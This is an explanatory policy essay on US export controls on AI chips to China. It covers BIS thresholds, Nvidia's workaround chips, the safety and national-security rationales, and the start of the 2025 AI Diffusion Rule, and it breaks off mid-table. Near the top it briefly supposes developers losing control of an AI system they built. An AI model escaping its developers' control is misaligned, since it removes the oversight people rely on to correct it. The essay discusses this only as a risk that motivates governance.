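# Chip export controls and the alliance of China hawks and AI safety advocates

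## Who supports chip controls, and why

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to build and run AI. Two groups in Washington have backed the restrictions for different reasons. China hawks want to keep China from matching or passing the United States in technology and military power. AI safety advocates want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, whoever builds it. For example, a terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen, or developers could lose control of a system they built.

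Mostly the same people now also support measures against the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. This second alliance is new, and nobody can yet tell how long it will last. The chip alliance has been through four years of disputes, which give some idea of where the two groups agree and where they disagree.

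### Why AI depends on a few chipmakers

A current AI model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve its predictions. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running the finished model for millions of users. People in the field call the computing power for both "compute". Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. Developers connect tens of thousands of these chips in data centres.

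AI models have reliably improved with more compute. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years. The rest of the growth came from developers buying more chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A developer without advanced chips can still build impressive specialised systems, but it will struggle to build the most capable general ones.

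Only a few firms can carry out each stage of making these chips. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a specialised factory makes it using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to figures from 2024 or earlier collected by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the ultraviolet machines. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot easily enter the market. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one, two or three manufacturers, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier countries control each have between 6 and 59 worldwide.

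### How an American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its list of controlled items describes them by technical parameters rather than brand name. For AI chips the main parameter is "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export chips that score 4,800 or more to China. Some chips with lower scores also need a licence if their performance is high enough for their size. BIS added this second test to stop companies from designing chips that score just below the threshold.

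Exporters can still ship a product that requires a licence if their application is approved. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that BIS must decide within 90 days or send the matter to the President, and that departments escalate disputes through a series of committees. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", an application is refused unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overcome the presumption, whereas "case-by-case" review has no such default.

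The choice between these standards can matter more than which chips are on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China from the first standard to the second. The revision covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, and sets conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory. The H200 stayed on the list and still needed a licence, but the change in how officials review applications was enough to make sales possible.

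BIS can also attach a licence requirement to a buyer or a use. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that need licences for goods others may buy freely, and the 2022 rules covered items bound for supercomputers in China. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that the requirement depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by buying through an office abroad. Instead of issuing a general rule, BIS sometimes sends one company what lawyers call an "is-informed letter", which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS told makers of chip-design software in the spring of 2025 that they needed licences for China, then withdrew the requirement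 in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and American law does not ordinarily govern what a Taiwanese factory ships to China. The foreign direct product rule gets around this by applying American controls to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or made the item in a plant with a major component that is itself the product of such technology. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, and the 2022 controls extended it again. In practice the rule leaves few gaps at the top of the market because, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls*, every high-end chip in the world has some American connection. It also means that Washington is regulating companies in friendly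 countries, whose governments may disagree with the controls.

### The competition case

Three weeks before the first of these rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The country had long followed a "sliding scale" approach, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan argued that this no longer suited the times.

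The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rule itself more narrowly, citing China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology serves the armed forces. BIS has named new weapons, nuclear arms and espionage among the possible uses of advanced chips. A government worried only about those uses could block military buyers and still let a Chinese online shop buy GPUs, whereas one that wants the largest possible lead has to hold back the whole Chinese AI industry. Military-civil fusion connects the two aims, because if American exporters cannot tell which civilian customers will pass technology to the army, keeping chips from the army means keeping them from nearly everyone in China. The strength of that argument depends on how much civilian compute ends up in military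 hands, which outsiders cannot easily check.

In Congress, the case for chip controls is also partly moral. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best chips for its army, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Republicans on the committee agreed with him about the policy, but *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024) found that American politicians seldom spell out what they fear from a China equipped with AI.

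The most ambitious argument for controls concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, even a short lead matters a great deal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this belief spread among Biden officials and disputes what it assumes about China. Beijing's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, although the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI. If Transformer is right, the case for controls as a way to win a race to AGI would be much weaker, but the narrower military case would still stand.

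Critics have a more practical complaint, that the controls help the Chinese firms they are meant to hold back. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the first restrictions, argues that Chinese chip designers could not compete with Nvidia because they had too few customers, and had too few customers because they could not compete. Shutting Nvidia out sends its Chinese revenue to those firms. On the other side, the Congressional Research Service notes that China set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Some of the industry's growth would therefore presumably have come without the controls, and the two sides disagree about how much the controls speed it up.

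### Why safety advocates settled on chips

People who want to govern AI for safety could target the data, the algorithms, the people, the chips or the finished models. Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of the argument for targeting chips, which rests on four properties.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a data centre can cover several football fields. Chips are also excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them, by disconnecting the chips if necessary. It is much harder to keep people from using a published algorithm, because copies of the paper can circulate even after its author takes the original down. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count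 chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government needs to win over only a handful of companies.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI on these four properties, and only compute scored "high" on all of them. Data and algorithms rated low for detectability. So did trained models, which helps explain why securing their weights is a different kind of problem from controlling chips. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute.

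Another reason to act early in the chain is that training is the last stage that requires a large amount of compute and time. A finished model takes far less compute to run than it took to train, and a thief can copy it, so copies may be anywhere by the time a regulator looks for dangerous uses.

Sastry and colleagues also listed reasons the argument might fail. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with fewer chips. Some narrow systems, in biology for example, may be dangerous without needing much compute. Controls also give their targets a motive to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. A government that decides who may have computing power holds a great deal of power itself, so Sastry and colleagues wanted controls to leave small-scale users alone. They did not agree among themselves about which policies were desirable. Safety advocates have proposed using chip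 controls for three distinct purposes.

### Three safety cases

One purpose of chip controls is to limit the number of actors who can build dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and the chips could report their approximate location and shut down if they crossed a border without authorisation. The paper aims these measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and argues that rival great powers share an interest in them.

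China does not fit that description. The argument supports controls on China only with an extra premise, such as that Chinese developers would take fewer precautions, or would publish or lose models that others could misuse. Terrorists are also unlikely to buy 20,000 GPUs. They would more plausibly obtain a model that someone else had trained, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat the security of model weights alongside that of chips.

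Another purpose of chip controls is to keep the leading developer far enough ahead that it has time to be cautious. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a worrying model and still lead. If it were six weeks ahead, it would lose its lead during the same delay, so it would be strongly tempted to skip the tests. Sastry and colleagues come close to this idea when they include "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the things compute policy might do.

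The weak point is that export controls don't make the leader slow down. If American companies set the pace of AI development, holding back Chinese companies doesn't change it, and a longer lead improves safety only if someone uses the time for safety work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has described an "entente" in which, according to Transformer, allied democracies scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. That plan would widen the lead, whatever else Amodei hopes to do with the time.

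Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a large lead in AI would provoke rivals. They expect great powers to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds rather than accept a big disadvantage, first by hacking and in the extreme by striking data centres. If they are right, the lead that Sullivan wanted for competition, and that some safety advocates want for caution, might leave less time for caution.

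The last purpose is to make an international agreement verifiable. A promise to limit dangerous training is worth little if nobody can check whether the other side keeps it, and large clusters of chips are among the few things an inspector could look for. Belfield imagines an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would certify each country's oversight of advanced AI. Export controls would keep the best chips from countries without certification, which would give them a reason to join.

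This case for controls works only if countries can gain access to chips by accepting inspections. A country that expects to be denied chips whatever it does has no reason to let inspectors in. The offer also loses value as that country learns to make its own chips, so this case depends more on timing than the others do. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if scaling stopped working, or if developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites.

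### Sellers, cloud companies and rival hawks

Companies that sell chips lose customers under every version of the policy. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Cloud companies, which buy chips in bulk and rent out their use, want to build data centres in many countries without asking permission for each. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, has opposed tighter controls.

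Commercial interest explains only part of the opposition. Some people who want to beat China as much as any hawk does think the way to do it is to sell it chips. David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. The Congressional Research Service reports both the hope that sales would keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers and the objection that they would fill the gap in China's abilities that the controls had opened.

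Support for chip controls depends a good deal on beliefs about AGI. People who think AGI is close, and that the first to reach it wins, will not want to sell the chips needed to build it, while those who expect a long contest for customers, as in mobile networks, will care more about market share. Opposition to broad limits has also crossed party lines. In January 2025 Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "draconian" restrictions. By then Michael Kratsios, a technology official in both Trump administrations, had endorsed export limits on some technology and government promotion of the rest.

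"China hawk" and "AI safety advocate" are therefore simplified types, based on a person's main reason for supporting a policy, and many people have two. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is an example. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt, once the head of Google, chaired a national commission that warned of China's progress in AI. Wang, when he led the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Their paper calls for verification and inspections, as well as AI weapons and more American chip factories.

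Concerns about China and AI safety have been mixed since the policy began. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces key work on the controls to a small circle that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission. Careers like his suggest that some of the people who shaped the controls held both concerns themselves. Members of the circle overlapped at the White House and at a Georgetown research centre that had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

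### Two ideas about mixed alliances

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) offers one way to understand people who want the same rule for different reasons. It describes judges, who often agree on who should win a case, and on a modest explanation of why, while disagreeing about the deeper principle. When they can't agree on the principle, they settle a more specific question instead. Sunstein thought this promoted stability and let people who disagree show each other respect.

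Scholars of AI policy have since applied the idea to a dispute in their own field between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more powerful future systems. The scholars argued that both sides could support the same concrete rules without first settling whose fears mattered more. But such agreements can be brittle, because the parties haven't worked out where their agreement ends and may find out only when they reach that point. A vague agreement may be worse, since it can look like consensus without producing any policy.

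"Do not sell China the best chips" is a good example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties support a very concrete policy for different reasons. On his account, the agreement should hold until someone raises a question on which those reasons lead to different answers, such as whether to sell China the second-best chips or whether to restrict sales to Poland.

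The other, less flattering idea comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983). Yandle noticed that laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted less competition. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) added that bootleggers care most about a rule's details. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday drinking. They can also leave it to the Baptists to make sure the rule is enforced.

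If safety advocates are the Baptists in Yandle's theory, most hawks are a poor fit for the bootleggers, because they make no money from chip controls and see national security as a moral cause. American AI developers fit better, because the controls leave their Chinese rivals with worse chips. Nvidia, which loses sales, is in the position of the bar owner. A developer's stated reasons may still be sincere, which is consistent with Yandle's theory. But the theory suggests that a company backing controls for commercial advantage will favour limits on what its foreign rivals can buy and lose enthusiasm when someone proposes a limit on what everyone may train. A bootlegger would likewise support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking.

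Yandle also wrote that such coalitions can break up for reasons including new technology and new information about who really benefits. Either could happen with chip controls. China may learn to make its own chips, or evidence may show that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers more than they have hurt them.

### What each rationale predicts

Every argument above can support refusing to sell Nvidia's best chip to a Chinese military laboratory, so that refusal reveals very little about anyone's motives. Other decisions reveal more. The table shows what each rationale implies when taken alone and followed consistently, though few people reason that way. The rationales differ most over American developers. The competition case gives no reason to restrain them, but at least two of the safety cases fail unless someone restrains them.

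| | Competition with China | Fewer dangerous actors | A longer lead, spent on caution | A verifiable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes without chips | China, and Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Anyone likely to build, leak or misuse dangerous models, in any country | Whoever is closest behind the leader | Any country that refuses inspection |
| How allies fare | They get chips readily, under pressure to copy American controls | They get chips if they can secure and account for them | They get chips unless they pass them on or join the race | They accept the same inspections as everyone else |
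| What enforcement is for | Stopping China from gaining compute by smuggling or renting | Knowing where every advanced chip is | Keeping the gap from closing | Building a monitoring system that rivals can trust |
| Whether limits also bind American developers | No, since limits at home waste the lead | Yes, at least on security and on the riskiest models | Yes, or the lead buys no caution | Yes, since the other side will demand it |
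| What would justify lifting the controls | An end to the rivalry, or proof that the controls strengthen China | Reliable safeguards among buyers, or dangerous models that need few chips | Solving the main safety problems, or losing the lead anyway | Joining the agreement and passing inspection |

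## The October 2022 controls on China

On 7 October 2022 BIS published the rule that first brought China hawks and AI safety advocates together. It applied only to China and put no limits on American AI developers, so both groups could support it without settling the questions that later divided them.

Part of the policy had become public five weeks earlier, on 1 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, stopping sales of their best AI chips to China. According to CSIS, the news caused weeks of confusion about what the government was doing. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the controls surprised Nvidia. Companies also had little chance to object to the full rule before it took effect. BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China and put every part of the rule into force by 21 October, with comments due in December.

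### What the rule covered

The limits on chips applied only to those that scored at least 4,800 on processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), which the law firm Covington wrote for its clients, gives the second figure. The data-rate condition reflects how developers train large models. Thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly swap results, so slow links leave them idle. A gaming card may calculate quickly, but it rarely needs fast links to other cards. BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rule extended the limits to GPUs made outside the United States, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2022).

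A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them, so BIS also restricted chipmaking tools. Whether a tool needed a licence depended largely on what the Chinese factory produced. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was roughly 14 or 16 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area. Memory chips had separate limits. BIS promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, and a temporary licence let firms keep using Chinese plants for some products meant for other countries.

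Besides restricting goods, the rule required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory develop or produce advanced chips. Earlier limits on such work generally applied only if the person knew it served a weapons programme. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had weakened this test, because an engineer who services a machine in Shanghai often cannot tell who will use the chips it makes.

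### How Nvidia designed around the first threshold

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, a little above the threshold. The A100 also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. It met both conditions, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence.

Nvidia had to change only one of the two numbers to avoid the rule. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, which still scored 4,992. It then made a similar version of the A100's successor, the H100, called the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside both products as basically identical to the restricted ones. Apart from its slower links, the H800 differed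 mainly in being worse at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more to physicists than to AI developers.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on link speed. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so Nvidia could no longer freely sell the A800 to China. The new performance density test also covered chips that scored as little as 1,600 if they had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. Rhodium Group's *All In* credits BIS with unusual agility for rewriting its thresholds within a year, and notes that the revision also led AMD to stop considering Chinese versions of its own chips.

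Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls in the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure of density from the start. For about a year before that measure took effect, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as almost anything on the market. Nvidia also designed a chip, the H20, to get around the 2023 rule. It scores 2,368, just under a further limit of 2,400.

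### The White House group and its reasons

The push for the controls came mainly from the White House. Buchanan recalls a small group that arrived there in 2021, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, all convinced that computing power was important. Part of their evidence was a 2020 paper in which Dario Amodei and others, several of whom later founded Anthropic, described mathematically how models improve with more compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, seemed to confirm this. Senior officials were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope".

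A week before the rule came out, Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, explained in Brookings' *Global China* (2022) how the government chose its targets. He wanted to restrict technologies that would take a rival years to copy and that China could not buy from another country, since otherwise American firms would lose sales without keeping the technology from China. Chipmaking machines easily met the first test but did less well on the second, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important ones and their governments had not yet agreed to similar limits.

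Sullivan also saw a model in the restrictions that the United States and its allies placed on Russia in 2022. In his September speech that year, he said they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, as well as deny it technology. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also interprets the October rule as designed to degrade Chinese AI gradually. A fixed threshold has that effect as long as chips elsewhere keep improving. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer held to a fixed limit falls behind by a factor of more than four in three years.

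The official reasons for the rule were weapons, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, but some of the people behind it were thinking about language models. Chhabra, who by 2025 was head of national security policy at Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, even though nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand. He said China did use such chips for weapons work, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer guessed that this work took 0.5 to 2 per cent of the chips.

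Buchanan instead emphasizes the official justification, insisting that everything in it was true and that it was enough to support the policy without any assumption about AGI. The two accounts are compatible, since the military case could have been enough for the government as a whole while some officials cared more about where language models were heading.

Sullivan's own explanation is closer to the first of these. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could turn into a military or intelligence advantage. He later changed his view of which chips belonged on the restricted list because of language models. He said he took the existential risks of AI seriously but found them "too imponderable" to be his main focus.

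Others in Washington understood the aim more broadly. In *‘An Act of War’* (Palmer, 2023), Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official, said that the United States had identified areas of technology in which China "should not advance", and that these happened to be the areas that would drive future economic growth. Sullivan would dispute that description, as he says he wanted the limits to be narrow enough to leave gaming and other ordinary uses alone.

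Buchanan calls himself a maximalist and wishes the government had done more and acted sooner. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, well before 2024. He also suggests that the United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools from the start instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese.

It is harder to say who in the government wanted more limited controls. The Commerce Department is the obvious candidate, since it has to process licences and deal with exporters who lose business. Buchanan mentions only a slow process among several agencies, and a colleague who told him that he had worked out the theory but "what we're doing here is practice". He thinks some caution was fair, because the policy cut off a very large country from the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Commerce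 supported the rule publicly. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, discussed it three weeks after its release in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

### Did longtermists drive the policy?

Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. Many worry that AI could cause a catastrophe that ended humanity, which would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2023 an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that longtermists had strongly influenced the October 2022 controls and were helping to start a new cold war with China.

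Several facts behind this claim are public. Jason Matheny, a former existential risk researcher at Oxford, was the first director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In September 2020 he urged Congress to seek joint controls with allies on the machines that make advanced chips. He then worked on technology and national security in the White House, and left to run the RAND Corporation a few months before the rule appeared. Khan published a series of papers at CSET calling for chip controls, argued for them before the Senate in March 2021, and joined the National Security Council soon afterwards.

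The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, saying that former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking, and that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the centre. According to the article, people concerned with AI safety first saw compute as a way to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and the focus shifted to China only in 2021 and 2022. The author is a critic who considers that shift a serious mistake, but Buchanan's list of names supports the claim about personnel.

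So people from institutions with links to AI safety did help to design the controls. The inference that they acted for longtermist reasons is weaker, because a foundation's grant to a research centre reveals little about what each researcher there believes. The Jacobin article also quoted the rule's warnings about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and suggested that they could have come from a CSET paper. That is possible, but a Pentagon official with no interest in longtermism might have written the same warnings.

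The article also counted Eric Schmidt among the longtermists. One critic in the effective altruist debate that followed replied that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and had, if anything, done a great deal to speed up AI, but accepted that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls. Another participant thought that disowning Schmidt was too easy, and argued that if influential people do harmful things in the name of AI risk, the movement that spread the concern should count that against itself.

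Schmidt's commission is awkward evidence for the claim. It recommended that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in microelectronics, which is close to the approach Sullivan abandoned in September 2022 when he called for the largest possible lead. On this point the White House went further than the commission that supposedly shaped its policy.

The strongest reply is that the national-security case was enough on its own, since people could support earlier restrictions on China without worrying about human extinction. Allen's 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, traces the strategy back to the first Trump administration, which penalised the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and in 2020 cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips.

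But this reply explains the government's willingness to restrict chips better than its decision to restrict AI chips, for a whole country, almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. That decision depended on expecting large gains from scaling, and in 2021 people in and around the AI safety community were unusually likely to expect them. Their influence on the target and the timing therefore looks well supported. Without them, a hawkish administration would probably have adopted a similar rule, but perhaps a year or two later, when Chinese companies already had many more chips.

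### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese executives have said the chip shortage hurts. Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the lack of GPUs the most severe difficulty his industry faced, and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term. These statements carry some weight because the speakers had no obvious reason to tell Washington its policy was working. Allen believes that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China, though this is an informed guess that can't be tested.

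China's own chips have not filled the gap so far. Huawei launched an AI chip made with a 7-nanometre process in 2019, before Nvidia had one on sale, but relied on a Taiwanese factory to make it. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years, in large part because of the earlier ban on extreme ultraviolet machines rather than the October rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate Nvidia's H200 only marginally above Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, but Chinese companies make too few chips. The paper cites an estimate that production capacity at Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

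China hawks see this shortage as the main achievement of the controls, because the number of chips limits how widely an army or an economy can use AI. The shortage matters just as much to people who hope to trade chips for inspections.

Critics expect the controls to end the shortage sooner, by pushing China to make its own chips. Allen agrees that American restrictions made Chinese leaders and companies much keener on self-reliance, but he distinguishes wanting it from achieving it. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. China also came to dominate solar cells, which the United States had not restricted. Allen cites a 2024 review of China's chip industry by Bernstein Research, which found that progress depended more on how difficult each technology was than on whether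 Washington had restricted it. This weakens the claim that controls always speed up China's progress, though it doesn't prove that they slow it.

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. In late 2024 and early 2025 it released V3 and R1, two models that came close to the best American ones and were reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to get around the first rule, and DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the training work to compensate. Liang has said that the restrictions still forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

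DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until October 2023, so its success is partly evidence of how loose the first threshold was. It also shows how much a skilled team can do with a few thousand good chips, which should trouble safety advocates more than hawks. A national chip shortage can hold back an army that needs AI everywhere, but it does much less to stop one well-supplied laboratory from building a powerful model and publishing the weights, as DeepSeek did. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese models lacked the safeguards against helping with biological and other weapons that companies such as Anthropic consider important, although Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's models and did not find them dangerous.

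In late 2026 the best open Chinese models were still some months behind the American leaders. Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite this gap as evidence. Chhabra thinks the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity. The Cairo Review argues that the controls have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and worsened relations with Beijing, without stopping Chinese companies from building advanced models.

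Del Sozzo and colleagues made a more exact but narrower comparison, between the score of the best chip available in the United States and that of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. Under the thresholds in force in 2025, the American chip scored 23.6 times as high. When the US government agreed that December to let Nvidia sell the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as it would have been under the original 2022 thresholds.

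These ratios describe what the law allows rather than what China has. They leave out smuggled chips, Chinese chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. They also leave out memory, which matters a great deal for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to keep the technology from spreading to America and the rest of Europe.

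A temporary gap may be enough for supporters of the controls. Buchanan says the best defence of the policy is that it "buys us time", and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. By using the time, he mainly means getting the newest models into the armed forces and intelligence agencies before China does the same. To judge whether the time was used for caution, safety advocates who want a longer lead for that purpose would have to look at how American developers have behaved since 2022, because figures on Chinese chips don't measure this.

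## The AI Diffusion Rule and chips for partner countries

The controls of 2022 and 2023 covered China and countries that might pass chips on to it. In January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, though exemptions and quotas spared most buyers from needing one. It also placed the first export control on model weights. China hawks had agreed that China should not have the best chips, but they disagreed about how many chips should go to countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

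BIS had previously worried about small shipments, because a foreign army or intelligence service can use even a few advanced chips. Its new concern was large clusters, since a government that controls where companies build them has some control over who can train the most capable models. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and BIS thought that exports even to a close ally carried some risk of theft or diversion. BIS also said that a staged spread would allow "the development of safety mitigations before the most advanced model weights" and the largest clusters reached other countries.

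### Three groups of countries

Eighteen allies got the easiest terms: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and eleven other European countries. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent chips being diverted and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies from these places could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. A company's nationality mattered as well as its location, so the Berlin office of an Indian firm did not qualify.

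For China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, more than twenty in all, nothing changed. BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which the rule's critics called Tier 2. It included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The list of allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. Most countries in the middle group had not needed a licence before the rule. The rule capped the computing power that each country's companies could import under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027, and the cap was the same for India as for Malta.

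### How a Polish company could buy chips

A data-centre company headquartered in Warsaw could buy Nvidia H100s in several ways, depending on how many it wanted. BIS measured purchases by adding up the chips' performance scores, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

| Route | Limit in performance points | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
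| Ordinary licence | 790 million for the whole country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | 1.58 billion for the whole country, 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| Validated company | 1.58 billion per company at the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |

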